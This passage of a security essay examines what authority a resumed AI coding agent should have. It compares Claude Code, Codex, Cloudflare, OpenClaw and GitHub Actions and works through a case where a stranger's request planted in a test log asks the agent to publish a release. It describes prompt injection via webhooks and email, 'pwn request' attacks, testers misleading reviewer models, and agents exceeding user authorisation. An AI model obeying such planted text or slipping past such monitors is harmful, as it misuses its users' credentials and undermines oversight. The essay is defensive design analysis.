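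A channel can also carry approvals. When a tool call needs permission, Claude Code gives the request a five-letter ID and sends it to the channel, which can forward it to the user's phone. A reply of "yes" with that ID goes to the harness and never reaches the model as text. The harness accepts it only if the ID matches an open request, and the answer covers only that call. If an ID occurs twice in a session, the harness ignores any channel reply that uses it, so an answer to one request can't approve another. This resembles a hardware interrupt, where the event supplies only a number that selects something already in place. The harness still relies on the channel to check who replied.

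Timers can also add prompts to an open session. These prompts run under the session's permissions, but they can do slightly less than the same words typed by the user. According to Anthropic, a built-in command in a scheduled prompt, such as the one for changing permissions, reaches the model as plain text and does not run.

Claude Code also has a built-in maintenance prompt for users who schedule a recurring check without writing their own instructions. It tells the agent to continue unfinished work, but to push or delete something only if this continues what the transcript already authorised. On Thursday the agent would find Ana's request for a release in the transcript, and the rule would not lead it to check whether she is still allowed to make one.

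### Scheduled runs in the cloud

Claude Code's routines, which the first section described, are now called cloud scheduled tasks. The model receives the saved prompt as its assignment. Anthropic treats the trigger as evidence only that an authorised session on the user's account stored the prompt earlier. The trigger is not live input from the user and cannot count as approval for anything the agent does during the run.

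A program that triggers a task through the API can include text, such as an error report. The harness puts this text in a block marked as untrusted, with an instruction to ignore any requests inside unless the saved prompt provides for them. Each task has its own access token, which can only start that task. Someone who stole the token could start runs and supply text, but the text would not have the same authority as the owner's instructions. If Ana's test log arrived this way, the stranger's request to release would come with that warning, but the warning would work only if the model heeded it.

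Most runs start in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. Some actions still wait for a person, as does the whole run if the classifier has blocked too many actions. Anthropic's comparison of scheduling options less precisely lists cloud runs as having no permission prompts. In a project, a run may continue an existing thread of work instead of starting a new session. It then uses the thread's current mode, even if someone changed it the day before.

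In Accept edits mode, one permission depends on what started the run. The agent may publish a new private web page without asking if the run started on schedule or because the owner pressed a button, but it has to ask first if an API call or a GitHub event started the run. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but people other than the owner can often trigger API calls and GitHub events. The rule doesn't apply in auto mode.

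The agent acts through the user's accounts. Its commits carry the user's GitHub name, and its Slack messages appear as the user's. In a new task, the agent can read from and write to all of the user's connected services unless the user removes some.

Because these connections are live, a change in the user's rights can take effect without a special step at resume. If the GitHub connection has expired when a run is due, Claude Code skips the run, and after 72 hours without a connection it turns the task off. GitHub also applies its branch rules to the access the user connected. If Ana's employer had removed her repository access on Wednesday, GitHub would presumably refuse Thursday's push. A separate release token stored for the task would not get this check unless the registry made one.

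### Hosted sessions and workflow libraries

OpenAI's Agents API, which lets developers build on agent sessions that OpenAI hosts, sends webhooks in the other direction, from OpenAI to the developer's server. According to OpenAI's *Session webhooks*, they notify the developer when a session starts work, becomes idle, fails or needs something, such as the result of a function that the developer's software runs or a connection to the session's sandbox.

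OpenAI signs these notices so that the server can verify where they came from. A notice that a session needs a function result does not include the details of the call. The server has to fetch the session's current state to find out what is still pending, which also keeps it from acting on an old message. If the session is waiting for a sandbox, the server can start one. The API holds the waiting request for up to five minutes and continues it once the sandbox starts, without anyone resending it.

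The sandbox connects with its own key, and OpenAI tells developers to keep the application's main API key outside the sandbox. This limits what code in the sandbox can reach. A valid signature on one of these notices shows that OpenAI sent it, but the documentation for the notices does not address whether the person behind the session still has the rights they had when it started.

Anthropic's managed agents keep their access tokens in the vault described in the first section, so a replacement token would take effect at the next call, whatever the session's log contains.

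On Cloudflare's platform, developers decide nearly everything about authority in their own code. Cloudflare explains that every kind of waking event reaches the same stored agent, with the same state. In the sample code for GitHub events, the agent recognises the event by the web address it was sent to and then processes the contents. A similar example marks a task as complete when a message to the right address reports success. Neither example checks who sent the message. A careful developer would add that check to these teaching examples, but anyone who copied them unchanged would be treating the address as proof of authority.

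Cloudflare is much more specific about recovering interrupted work. If a crash cuts off a model's answer, the platform saves the partial text and by default continues or retries the turn when it is safe to do so. For Anthropic's models, Cloudflare suggests sending an artificial user message that asks the model to continue. This message has the same rank as one from a user, although no user wrote it, much like the webhook message in Saboo and Dong's sample code for Google's Agent Development Kit. Cloudflare also suggests that developers skip the continuation if the interrupted turn began more than a few minutes ago. The stated purpose is to avoid surprising the user, but the same check could stop an agent from acting on an old request.

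General workflow libraries leave similar decisions to the application. In LangGraph, which represents an agent as a graph of steps, a step can call *interrupt*, a function that saves the graph's state and pauses until the application supplies a value, such as a person's answer. The interrupted step then runs again from its beginning, so any action it took before the pause happens twice unless the developer prevents it. Temporal, a system for long-running business processes, rebuilds a workflow by replaying its recorded history and reuses the results of completed steps. Both restore the work reliably, but neither can determine from an answer of "approved" whether the person who gave it had the right to approve, so the application has to establish that.

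### The products compared

In this table, "not stated" means that the documentation cited above for that product does not answer the question.

| Product and route | State that returns | Permission mode | Credentials | How the waking message arrives | Whether anyone is asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, by name in a terminal | Conversation, model, active goal, most unexpired schedules | Restored, except bypass and a few other cases | Those available to the user's account on the machine | As the user's next prompt | If the mode requires it |
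| Claude Code, non-interactive | Same | That of a new run; plan mode can return | Same | As a prompt on the command line | If the new mode requires it |
| Claude Code, through a channel | Session is already open | Unchanged | Same | In a tag that names the channel | If the mode requires it; a relayed answer covers one call |
| Claude Code, cloud task | None, unless the run continues a project thread | Usually auto; a thread keeps its current mode | The user's linked accounts | As a saved prompt that cannot count as approval | For some actions |
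| Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, headless tests | Conversation | Not restored | Those available to the user's account on the machine | As a prompt on the command line | Not tested |
| Docker's agent | Session with its stored mode; other contents not stated | Kept, unless the user overrides it | Not stated | Not stated | If the stored mode requires it |
| OpenAI's Agents API | Session and its pending actions | Not stated | A separate key for the sandbox; otherwise not stated | As a function result or new input from the application | Not stated |
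| Cloudflare Agents | Saved data, schedules and checkpoints | Up to the developer's code | Up to the developer's code | As an event for the developer's code; recovery may add an artificial user message | Up to the developer's code |

The documentation for most of these products covers restoring state more fully than restoring authority. Cloudflare lists which kinds of data survive a restart and which are lost, and OpenAI describes what happens if a sandbox reconnects within five minutes. Claude Code is a partial exception, because Anthropic sets out the permission mode for each way of resuming, but the mode is only one part of authority. One likely reason is that missing state makes the agent forget its task or fail, which developers notice quickly, while an agent with outdated authority keeps working.

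The products do recheck some things. Claude Code restores auto mode only if the user's account still qualifies for it, and it loads an agent's definition from the session's original folder only if the user has trusted that folder. Cloud tasks stop if the organisation turns the feature off or the user's subscription is paused. These checks concern the user's relationship with the product, so after moving to another team, Ana could pass them all on Thursday and still have no right to release the library.

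## The view that a session keeps the authority it had

The simplest answer is that a resumed agent may do whatever it could do before it stopped. Ana's agent could run the tests and push to one branch on Monday, so it can do both on Thursday. If nothing blocked it from publishing a release on Monday, it should be free to publish one on Thursday too. Many products follow this rule at least in part, and the case for it is stronger than Ana's example suggests.

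### Why a pause should not change rights

Ana is still the principal, her request still stands, and the files are as the agent left them. The session only stopped running for a while, often for reasons unrelated to authority. Cloudflare, for example, shuts down an idle agent after about two minutes to save money. If the shutdown also removed the agent's authority, an agent that waited three minutes for a test run would have less authority than an identical one on a server that stays on. Developers would have a reason to keep idle agents running just to preserve their approvals.

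Asking again also works only if someone is there to answer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the default restrictions in OpenAI's Codex often make long background sessions impossible. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default prompts in Claude Code likewise prevent users from starting a large task and leaving it to run. When a scheduled task in Anthropic's desktop app meets a permission prompt, it stalls until someone opens the session and answers. Anthropic therefore advises users to run a new task once by hand and choose "always allow" at each prompt, so that later runs can skip most of them.

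Stopping can also do damage. Suppose Ana's release consists of two packages that depend on each other, and the session stops after the agent has published one. If the agent resumes without the right to publish the other, everyone who installs the library gets a mismatched pair. Finishing the release under slightly outdated rights would probably do less harm. But this argument applies only to work that has already begun. Ana's agent had not started the release on Monday, so holding it back on Thursday only delays it.

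This view also assumes that nothing has changed, which may not be true. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines whether an old authorisation remains valid after a change in the agent's model, harness, memory or phase of work. A host can replace the model and harness while a session is paused. OpenAI's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop* recommends storing a version marker with runs that may wait a while for approval, because models, prompts and tool definitions can change in the meantime. The marker is recommended because the stored run might not work with the new code, but the same changes could also make an approval apply to an agent that behaves differently.

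### How well people answer permission prompts

Defenders of continuity can cite a good deal of evidence that asking Ana again, the obvious alternative to keeping Monday's approvals, would offer little protection.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August. These rates prove little by themselves, since most requests are probably for harmless commands. Anthropic therefore also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving it had no effect.

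Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer at work, which may partly explain the low overall rate. It doesn't explain the decline, though the people who reach 50 prompts may also be the ones who click quickly.

Developers describe similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who reviewed code carefully, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted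 for how much respondents used agents. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar.

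The best evidence of change over time comes from a related activity, reviewing finished code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

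Too many prompts can also lead people to switch the checks off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of internal users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox, which in effect allows any program. One user had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links such habits to harm, counting 80 cases of automatic approval among 290 incident reports. A harness that remembers a few narrow approvals may therefore leave more control in place than one that asks so often that its users turn the checks off.

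But the same evidence also casts doubt on the approvals that the harness would restore. If a tester who has seen fifty prompts refuses only one dangerous command in twenty, an approval given at that point is poor evidence of what the person wanted. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, and that tools should not treat them as stable preferences. If Ana clicked through Monday's prompts without reading them, restoring her answers on Thursday prolongs the mistake.

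User fatigue also doesn't rule out asking a single question when a session resumes after three days. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may deserve rejection more often, but the gap suggests that people do consider a question about the whole task.

### Review by a second model

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to approval fatigue mainly by having a model review actions in the user's place. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but the reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask after the other three. OpenAI describes the change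 as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic and OpenAI both caution against relying completely on these reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues describe testers misleading OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

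For resumed sessions, this greatly weakens the argument from fatigue. A harness can judge an action when the agent proposes it, without interrupting Ana or relying on what she approved on Monday. It can also handle many refusals unattended, since the agent often finds another way to do the task. But in a non-interactive run, Claude Code ends the process after three refusals in a row or twenty in total, because there is nobody to ask, so some jobs will still end half-finished.

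The reviewing model can also give old consent too much weight. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted something, such as earlier approval for a similar action, as the user's consent. Ana's request to release once the tests pass was consent when she made it on Monday, and it would still look like consent on Thursday. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it would have no information about her move to another team.

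### What "the same authority" can include

The view has several versions, which differ in what the harness carries across the pause.

According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, resumed runs keep "the original transcript, plan history, and approvals". These approvals apparently don't include the permission mode, at least in scripted runs, since Codex did not restore it in the tests in *Ring-0 by Default*. Docker's agent does keep the mode. A harness that combined Codex's and Docker's behavior would return Ana's session to the state it was in on Monday, including any restrictions. Keeping restrictions is an underrated advantage of full restoration, because if Ana had told the agent to ask before every push, a reset could lose that instruction.

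**One version of this view restores only the permission mode.** Claude Code comes close to this when a user resumes a session by name in a terminal, although it also rereads saved rules and, according to Anthropic, never restores bypass mode. Without such limits, this version keeps the wrong part, because a mode covers whole classes of action, including ones nobody had thought of on Monday, while Ana's two discarded grants cover the specific commands she approved.

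**One version restores only named grants.** Scheduled tasks in Anthropic's desktop app are an example. Each run is a new session, but the "always allow" approvals belong to the task, and the user can review and revoke them on the task's page. This version fits Ana's case well because the agent can repair the test, run it and push the fix, but a release still needs a decision.

How much a grant covers depends on how the harness records it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user who overrides a refusal approves only that exact action for one retry in the same context, and the reviewer may still refuse. Other grants are much broader, such as rules that allow any Python program. Anthropic says Claude Code sets these rules aside in auto mode and applies them again when the user switches to another mode. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that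 "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts.

Even Ana's limited permission to run the test command may allow more than it appears to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that approving a routine-looking command that runs a script also approves whatever code the script contains. Ana's agent can edit the tests, so if the test process can access the release token, a test could use it to publish the library. The harness would record only an approved test run.

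**A developer can fix the policy when the session opens.** Rivet's *Approvals* describes this approach for agentOS, which runs agents in virtual machines. The developer chooses whether to allow every request (the default), reject every request or ask for approval. Nobody can change the choice later, so a webhook or a stranger's text can't loosen it. Ana's employer can't tighten it either, but can close the session or limit what the virtual machine can reach. Rivet treats those limits as the real security boundary and the approvals as advisory.

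Under the "ask" policy, a request stays open until someone answers it, the session ends, or a general limit of about 24.8 days passes. Ana could therefore approve a release three weeks after the agent proposed it, when both the code and her job may have changed.

A fixed policy also requires people to decide early, which they tend to avoid. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants decided on each action themselves, some had a model review the actions, and some set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the rule-setting group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the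 overreach than the people who decided on each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* describes a less rigid alternative, in which the user sets a limit on the agent's authority that nothing can raise at run time, but the authority in use can vary below that limit. This keeps the protection against a stranger's text and lets the harness reduce the agent's authority after a long pause.

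The table compares the four versions on Thursday. It assumes that a new session would ask before running a command that has no grant.

| What carries over | If Monday's mode asked about commands without a grant | If Monday's mode ran everything |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Tests and pushes run; a release waits for a person | Tests, pushes and a release all run |
| Only the mode | Tests, pushes and a release all wait | All run |
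| Only named grants | Tests and pushes run; a release waits | Same, because the new session asks |
| A policy fixed at the start | All wait, unless the policy allowed them from the start | All run until someone closes the session |

In every case the registry would accept the token. If a release needs a person's approval, that person is probably Ana, who might approve it out of habit. Asking her can confirm that she agrees to the release, but not that she still has the right to approve it.

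### What the context switch supports

The comparison with operating systems seems to favour letting a session keep its authority. A program that the kernel pauses for a month resumes at its next instruction, and its user doesn't have to log in again. It is hard to see why a pause should affect an agent's authority if it doesn't affect a program's.

But a context switch restores only the program's working state. The kernel checks rights separately, against its own identity record, when the program next tries to open a file. For an agent, the working state is the conversation, the plan and the point it has reached in the task. The equivalent of the kernel's record would be a record of Ana's current rights, stored outside the session, and none of the four versions includes one. The comparison is therefore a better argument for letting the agent resume its work than for letting it keep its earlier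 rights.

Defenders can reply that real kernels are less strict, since an open file descriptor keeps working after the file's owner has withdrawn access. This is sometimes deliberate, because it lets a server keep its log file open while giving up its other rights. And a program that lost access halfway through writing a file might leave it unusable. By the same reasoning, an agent that had permission to begin a job should be able to finish it.

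This is a good reply for rights as narrow as a descriptor, which covers one file and one kind of access. Ana's grant for pushes to a single branch is similarly narrow. A permission mode is broader, because it also applies to actions nobody has proposed yet. The release token is somewhere in between, because it serves one purpose but works for whatever the agent publishes before the token expires, including code Ana has never seen.

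Descriptors also normally disappear when the process ends. A program that restarts has to open its files again, and the kernel checks its permissions each time. Ana's session probably reloads from disk into a new process on Thursday, so a restart is the closer parallel. Hibernation is an exception because it restores open files, but kernel lockdown restricts it. At most, the comparison with descriptors justifies letting the agent keep its two narrow grants and repair the failed test. It doesn't justify a release that the agent had not begun when Ana lost the right to make one.

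## The view that the waking event sets the authority

In the view modelled on interrupts, the agent's authority depends on the event that wakes it, whereas restoring Monday's authority relies on a decision Ana made before she knew what that event would be. An administrator registers in advance which kinds of event may start work, what the agent should then do, and which rights it has while doing it. When an event arrives, the harness looks up its entry, much as a processor uses an interrupt's number to find a gate. The agent gets the rights registered for that event, regardless of which rights the session had when it stopped.

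For the library upgrade, Ana's employer might register these entries:

| Event | Task | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| A test fails on the upgrade branch | Find the fault and repair it | Read the code, run the tests, push to that branch |
| All tests pass | Ask a current maintainer whether to release | Read the code, send one message |
| A maintainer approves a release | Publish the approved version | Use the release token once |
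| Daily timer | Report progress | Read the code |

On Thursday, the failed test would authorize the agent to make a repair but not to use the release token. If the agent followed the stranger's request to publish, the attempt would fail because it had no credential. An administrator could also change an entry in one place, and the change would apply to every sleeping session the next time it woke.

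In its pure form, this view ignores the session's own limits. If Ana had left her session in a read-only mode, a failed test would still give it the right to push. A safer version allows only actions that both the event's entry and the session permit, so an event can remove rights but never add any. The drawback is that a maintainer's approval could not give Ana's session a release right it lacked, so the harness would have to run the release in another session.

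Some events are hard to write entries for. A restart after a crash has no purpose of its own, so the harness would have to record which event began the interrupted turn and continue under that event's entry. The harness would also have to handle events in separate turns. If a stranger's failure report and a maintainer's approval arrived together and shared a turn, the agent would hold the release token while it read the report.

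### How GitHub Actions ties rights to events

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, already works largely this way. A project stores scripts called workflows alongside its code, and GitHub runs them in response to events, such as a push of new code. Each run gets a token for the repository and may get the project's secrets, such as a password for a package registry.

The revealing case is a pull request (a proposal to change code) from a fork, which is a copy of the project that someone outside it can make and edit. This one act can trigger two events with similar names, as GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains:

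| | *pull_request* | *pull_request_target* |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file that runs | The version in the proposed change, which the outsider controls | The version on the project's own default branch |
| Repository token | Read-only | Can write |
| Other secrets | Withheld | Available |

The outsider does the same thing in both cases, but the rights differ because different code runs. GitHub gives few rights to code the outsider may have written and many to code the project's members have accepted. The event type therefore serves more to select a handler and the rights that suit it than to measure trust in the sender. The workflow's author has limited control over those rights. According to an older edition of GitHub's documentation, a workflow file typically can't grant write access to a run from a fork, though an administrator can through a separate setting.

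This arrangement fails when the trusted handler runs untrusted code. Developers often choose *pull_request_target* because their tests need a secret, such as a credential for a private registry. They then have the workflow fetch the outsider's version of the code and test it. Fetching the code is harmless by itself, but the next step may run the outsider's test script with access to the project's token and secrets. GitHub says this mistake, which it calls a "pwn request", has caused multiple supply-chain compromises. Other events that come with secrets, such as issue comments, have the same problem if the workflow fetches and runs outside code.

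In June, GitHub (2026) changed the standard tool for fetching code so that it blocks common forms of this mistake by default. The protection doesn't cover code that a workflow fetches by other means, and developers can switch it off with an option whose name includes "unsafe". GitHub also wrote a default policy that blocks *pull_request_target* in public repositories with no event policy of their own, and scheduled enforcement for 2 December 2026.

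Workflows share a cache of files, and a *pull_request_target* run can read the default branch's cache but by default can't write to it. Otherwise, a run that had handled an outsider's code could leave a file there for a more trusted run to use later. Agents that share notes or memories across sessions need a similar rule, because even when the waking event limits an agent's tools, the agent may still write something that a more powerful session will read.

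For agents, the main lesson is that assigning rights by event type depends on having a fixed handler. An interrupt handler is a short piece of kernel code, and a workflow stays fixed as long as it runs only the project's own code. An agent's handler is a model and everything it reads, so an outsider's text can influence it even if no step fetches and runs code. The rights in the entry still hold, but an administrator should choose them assuming that the model may follow the wrong text.

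### Who may trigger an event

By default, anyone who can write to a repository can trigger its workflows. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a public preview of rules that can separate these permissions. Administrators can write event rules, which determine which events may start workflows, and actor rules, which determine which people, roles and apps may trigger them. A contributor can then have permission to change code without permission to run the automation. GitHub checks these rules before a run starts. Previously, what ran depended on the workflow file in the commit that triggered it, so an attacker with access to the repository could change what ran by editing that file. Editing the file cannot change the new rules, just as ordinary programs cannot change a processor's table of handlers.

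The sender can also affect a run's rights. Dependabot is GitHub's own tool for updating libraries. According to an older edition of GitHub's documentation, its pull requests run as if they came from a fork, with a read-only token and no secrets. GitHub has no reason to distrust its own tool, but the updates bring in code that other people wrote, and Ana's agent is doing the same kind of work.

GitHub's system is still coarse because secrets belong to a whole repository or organisation, which GitHub (2026) acknowledges in its security roadmap makes them difficult to use safely. An event that needs one secret may therefore also give access to others. The entries for Ana's project avoid this by attaching the release token to a single event, but somebody has to write and maintain such entries for every project and every kind of event.

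### What a webhook signature proves

An agent that runs on a different system from the tests usually learns of a failed test through a webhook. The harness then has to check whether the message came from the claimed sender, whether that sender may wake this session, and whether the agent may follow instructions in the message. A valid signature only identifies the sender, though developers sometimes treat it as settling all three questions.

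GitHub and the receiving server share a secret. GitHub computes a short code from the secret and the exact contents of the message, using a method called HMAC-SHA256, and sends the code with the message. The server repeats the computation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Without the secret, nobody can forge a message or alter one without being detected.

Cloudflare's *Webhooks* includes this check, which the earlier sample code lacked, and warns that the signature covers only the body of the request. The web address and headers (labels sent alongside the body) may be false. If the address names a repository, the server should compare it with the name in the signed body and reject a mismatch. The warning matters even more if the event type determines the agent's rights. Cloudflare's example takes the type from an unsigned header and only records it, but a harness that used the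 type to select rights should first confirm it from the body.

A signature doesn't show that a message is new, either. Slack and Stripe include a timestamp so that the receiver can reject old messages, and Cloudflare shows how to store the IDs of past events and skip repeats. Without such a check, someone who captured a genuine report that all tests passed could resend it after a later test run failed.

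The sessions a sender may wake depend on what somebody has registered. Cloudflare's examples give each repository its own agent and select the agent by the repository's name in the signed body, so a message about one project can't wake another project's agent. But GitHub also sends signed webhooks about things that strangers do, such as opening an issue in a public repository. The harness therefore needs a rule about who caused the event, similar to GitHub's actor rules, as well as a rule about GitHub as the sender.

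Ana's webhook passes both checks because GitHub sent it and her employer's entry allows a failed test on this branch to wake the agent. But the signature covers the whole body, including the test log, so it proves only that the stranger's request was in the message GitHub sent.

To prevent script injection, GitHub advises treating the titles and bodies of issues and pull requests as potentially untrusted, along with less obvious fields such as branch names and email addresses. Ana's harness could follow this advice by writing the prompt from values that GitHub generates, such as the test result, and passing the log separately as tool output. The agent would still have to read the log to find the fault. It may properly follow the log to a line of code but not to the package registry, and it has only the model's judgement to tell the two apart. If that judgement is wrong, the damage is limited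 because the agent has no release token.

### Running the event in a separate session

Some designs handle the event in a new session instead of resuming the sleeping one. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, offers both options. According to OpenClaw's *Inbound webhooks*, outside services can't call the agent until its owner enables this.

OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes two addresses for such calls. A message to the "wake" address normally enters the agent's main session, while a message to the "agent" address starts a fresh session by default. Callers can use the "agent" address to continue an earlier session only if the owner lets them choose sessions and restricts the session names they may use. Both addresses accept the same shared token, which OpenClaw says grants "ingress access, not an authenticated sender identity". It advises owners who build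 wake messages from incoming data to use trusted notification text and leave out raw outside content.

A fresh session keeps outside text out of the main conversation, but it doesn't necessarily have fewer rights. According to OpenClaw, using a new conversation instead of an old one doesn't change tool permissions or the sandbox. Its built-in Gmail connection starts a separate session for each email, but unless the owner changes the setup, each session runs as the default agent, with that agent's tools and files. An owner who sees these separate sessions might wrongly conclude that a hostile email could do little.

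For untrusted mail, OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* recommends a dedicated reader agent whose only tool reports the session's status. The agent cannot access files, the command line or the web, and each email gets its own sandbox. The model is prompted to summarise the email as untrusted data and not to follow links or instructions in it. Permission rules from different parts of the configuration can only restrict one another, as in the E ∩ S version above. To test the setup, the owner sends an email from another account containing a harmless instruction, such as a request to follow a link, and counts any attempt to obey as a failure.

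The route back to the main agent is the weak point. Under OpenClaw's default settings, a separate run with no other destination can deliver its result to the main session, and agents can contact one another. The recommended reader doesn't announce its summaries, and the owner can turn off contact between agents or limit it to chosen pairs. Without these restrictions, the stranger's words could still reach the main agent inside a summary. GitHub warns of a similar problem when developers split a workflow into an unprivileged part that handles outside code and a privileged part that uses the results. The privileged part should treat files from the unprivileged part as untrusted.

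On Thursday, a restricted reader could return only the name of the failed test and a line number, in a fixed format. The stranger's request would never reach Ana's session, but neither would the error message, which the session may need to make the repair. Alternatively, a new session could do the whole repair with the rights in the event's entry. It would have no access to Monday's conversation and might undo a workaround that Ana had asked for. Separate sessions therefore suit self-contained tasks, such as sorting mail, better than the next step of a long task.

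### Prompts that arrive with a timer

A timer can pass on untrusted content, as a webhook can, even though it brings no new text from outside. It usually brings a stored prompt, which the agent itself may have written after reading something untrusted. OpenClaw's scheduler can add such a prompt to the main session as a "system event" or run the job in a separate session.

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that harnesses present stored goals and scheduled prompts to the model as user messages, whatever their origin. The instruction level therefore doesn't show whether a person asked for the work. A harness could avoid this by storing each prompt's author and sources with the schedule and using that record to choose the role when the timer runs out. The administrator's entry for the timer would still limit the agent's rights, but it couldn't show who wrote a particular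 prompt.

### Lowering a session after it reads untrusted text

An entry fixes the agent's rights when it wakes, before anyone knows what it will read. Ana's daily timer is harmless in itself, but the agent may then open a web page or an issue that a stranger wrote. A rule from the 1970s addresses this by reducing the agent's rights while it works.

In 1977 Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, published a model for protecting the integrity of data, meaning its protection from improper changes. Every program and every piece of data has an integrity level. In the strict version of the model, a program may not read data below its own level. A more flexible version, called the low-water-mark policy, lets the program read anything but lowers it to match. If *i(s)* is the level of a program *s* and *i(o)* the level of an object *o*, two rules apply:

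- After *s* reads *o*, its new level is the lower of *i(s)* and *i(o)*.
- *s* may write to *o* only if *i(o)* is no higher than *i(s)*.

The first rule keeps a program from passing on poor data it has read, and the second stops poor data from flowing upwards. The Multics hardware set a similar limit on single memory accesses, giving a pointer only the rights of the least privileged code that could have influenced it. Biba's policy extends the limit to everything the program does afterwards.

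Suppose the package registry is at level 3, the upgrade branch at level 2 and the test log at level 1 because strangers can add text to it. Ana's session starts at level 3. When it reads the log on Thursday, it drops to level 1 and can no longer release the library, however the model interprets the stranger's request. The harness doesn't have to detect the request or classify it as hostile.

But the session can't push its repair either, because the branch is at level 2. The strict version would be worse, since it would stop the agent from reading the log at all.

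### What a lowered session loses

Ana's employer could move the branch down to level 1, because someone reviews the code before a release. The agent could then push its repair. Any session that later read the branch would also drop to level 1, so no agent could release the library until a reviewer had accepted the code and raised its level. This is reasonable, because the rule would require a person's decision where outside influence could do the most damage.

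The loss to the session itself is harder to repair because the low-water-mark policy has no way to raise a program's level again. If a maintainer approved the release on Friday, Ana's session still couldn't publish it, because the log would remain part of its history. A new session could publish the reviewed code, but it wouldn't have the earlier conversation, in which Ana might have explained that two packages must go out together.

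Long sessions lose the most authority, because an agent that works for two weeks will almost certainly read something a stranger could have written, whereas an ordinary program may read a few files and end. The agent's authority level can only fall, and the notes and schedules it writes must carry the lower level too, or a later session could act on them with rights that this one had lost. After a few days, many sessions could be at the lowest level even though they hold the most useful context.

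*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system for agents that draws on Biba's model. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply whatever an individual agent decides. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, the type of action (read, write or execute), how sensitive the action is, and the integrity and privacy of what it returns. While the agent works, SEAgent records the flow of information between users, agents, tools and databases as a graph. One rule blocks any path from an external tool with "unfiltered" output to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Within one round of work, this has much the same effect as lowering the agent's integrity level.

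In tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated attacks, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. The tools had suitable labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent produced two false alarms. Both times, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment.

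Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use, which would remove the false alarms but also the protection against false or hostile text on a site that almost anyone can edit. SEAgent can also ask the user about a suspicious flow instead of blocking it, and the user can choose to always allow that pattern. Strict lowering creates pressure for both exceptions, and each weakens the rule for later work.

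The false-alarm test also has limited relevance to resumed sessions. Ji and colleagues condensed each conversation into a single request and switched off SEAgent's memory, so nothing the agent had read earlier could count against it.

To keep one round from wrongly affecting the next, SEAgent clears both the conversation and the graph after each round. If it kept both, a web search could block an unrelated request for a photo much later. If it kept the conversation but cleared the graph, a hostile sentence from the search could influence the next round without leaving a trace in the graph. SEAgent stores every past request and tool result with its origin, and a language model selects the entries that matter for the next request. The model may only copy entries, not rewrite them, and SEAgent restores each selected entry's links in the graph.

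The lower level thus belongs to the piece of text, not the session. On Friday, Ana's agent could keep its rights if it began the release with her instructions about the two packages but without Thursday's log. If the memory model also selected the log, the restriction would return.

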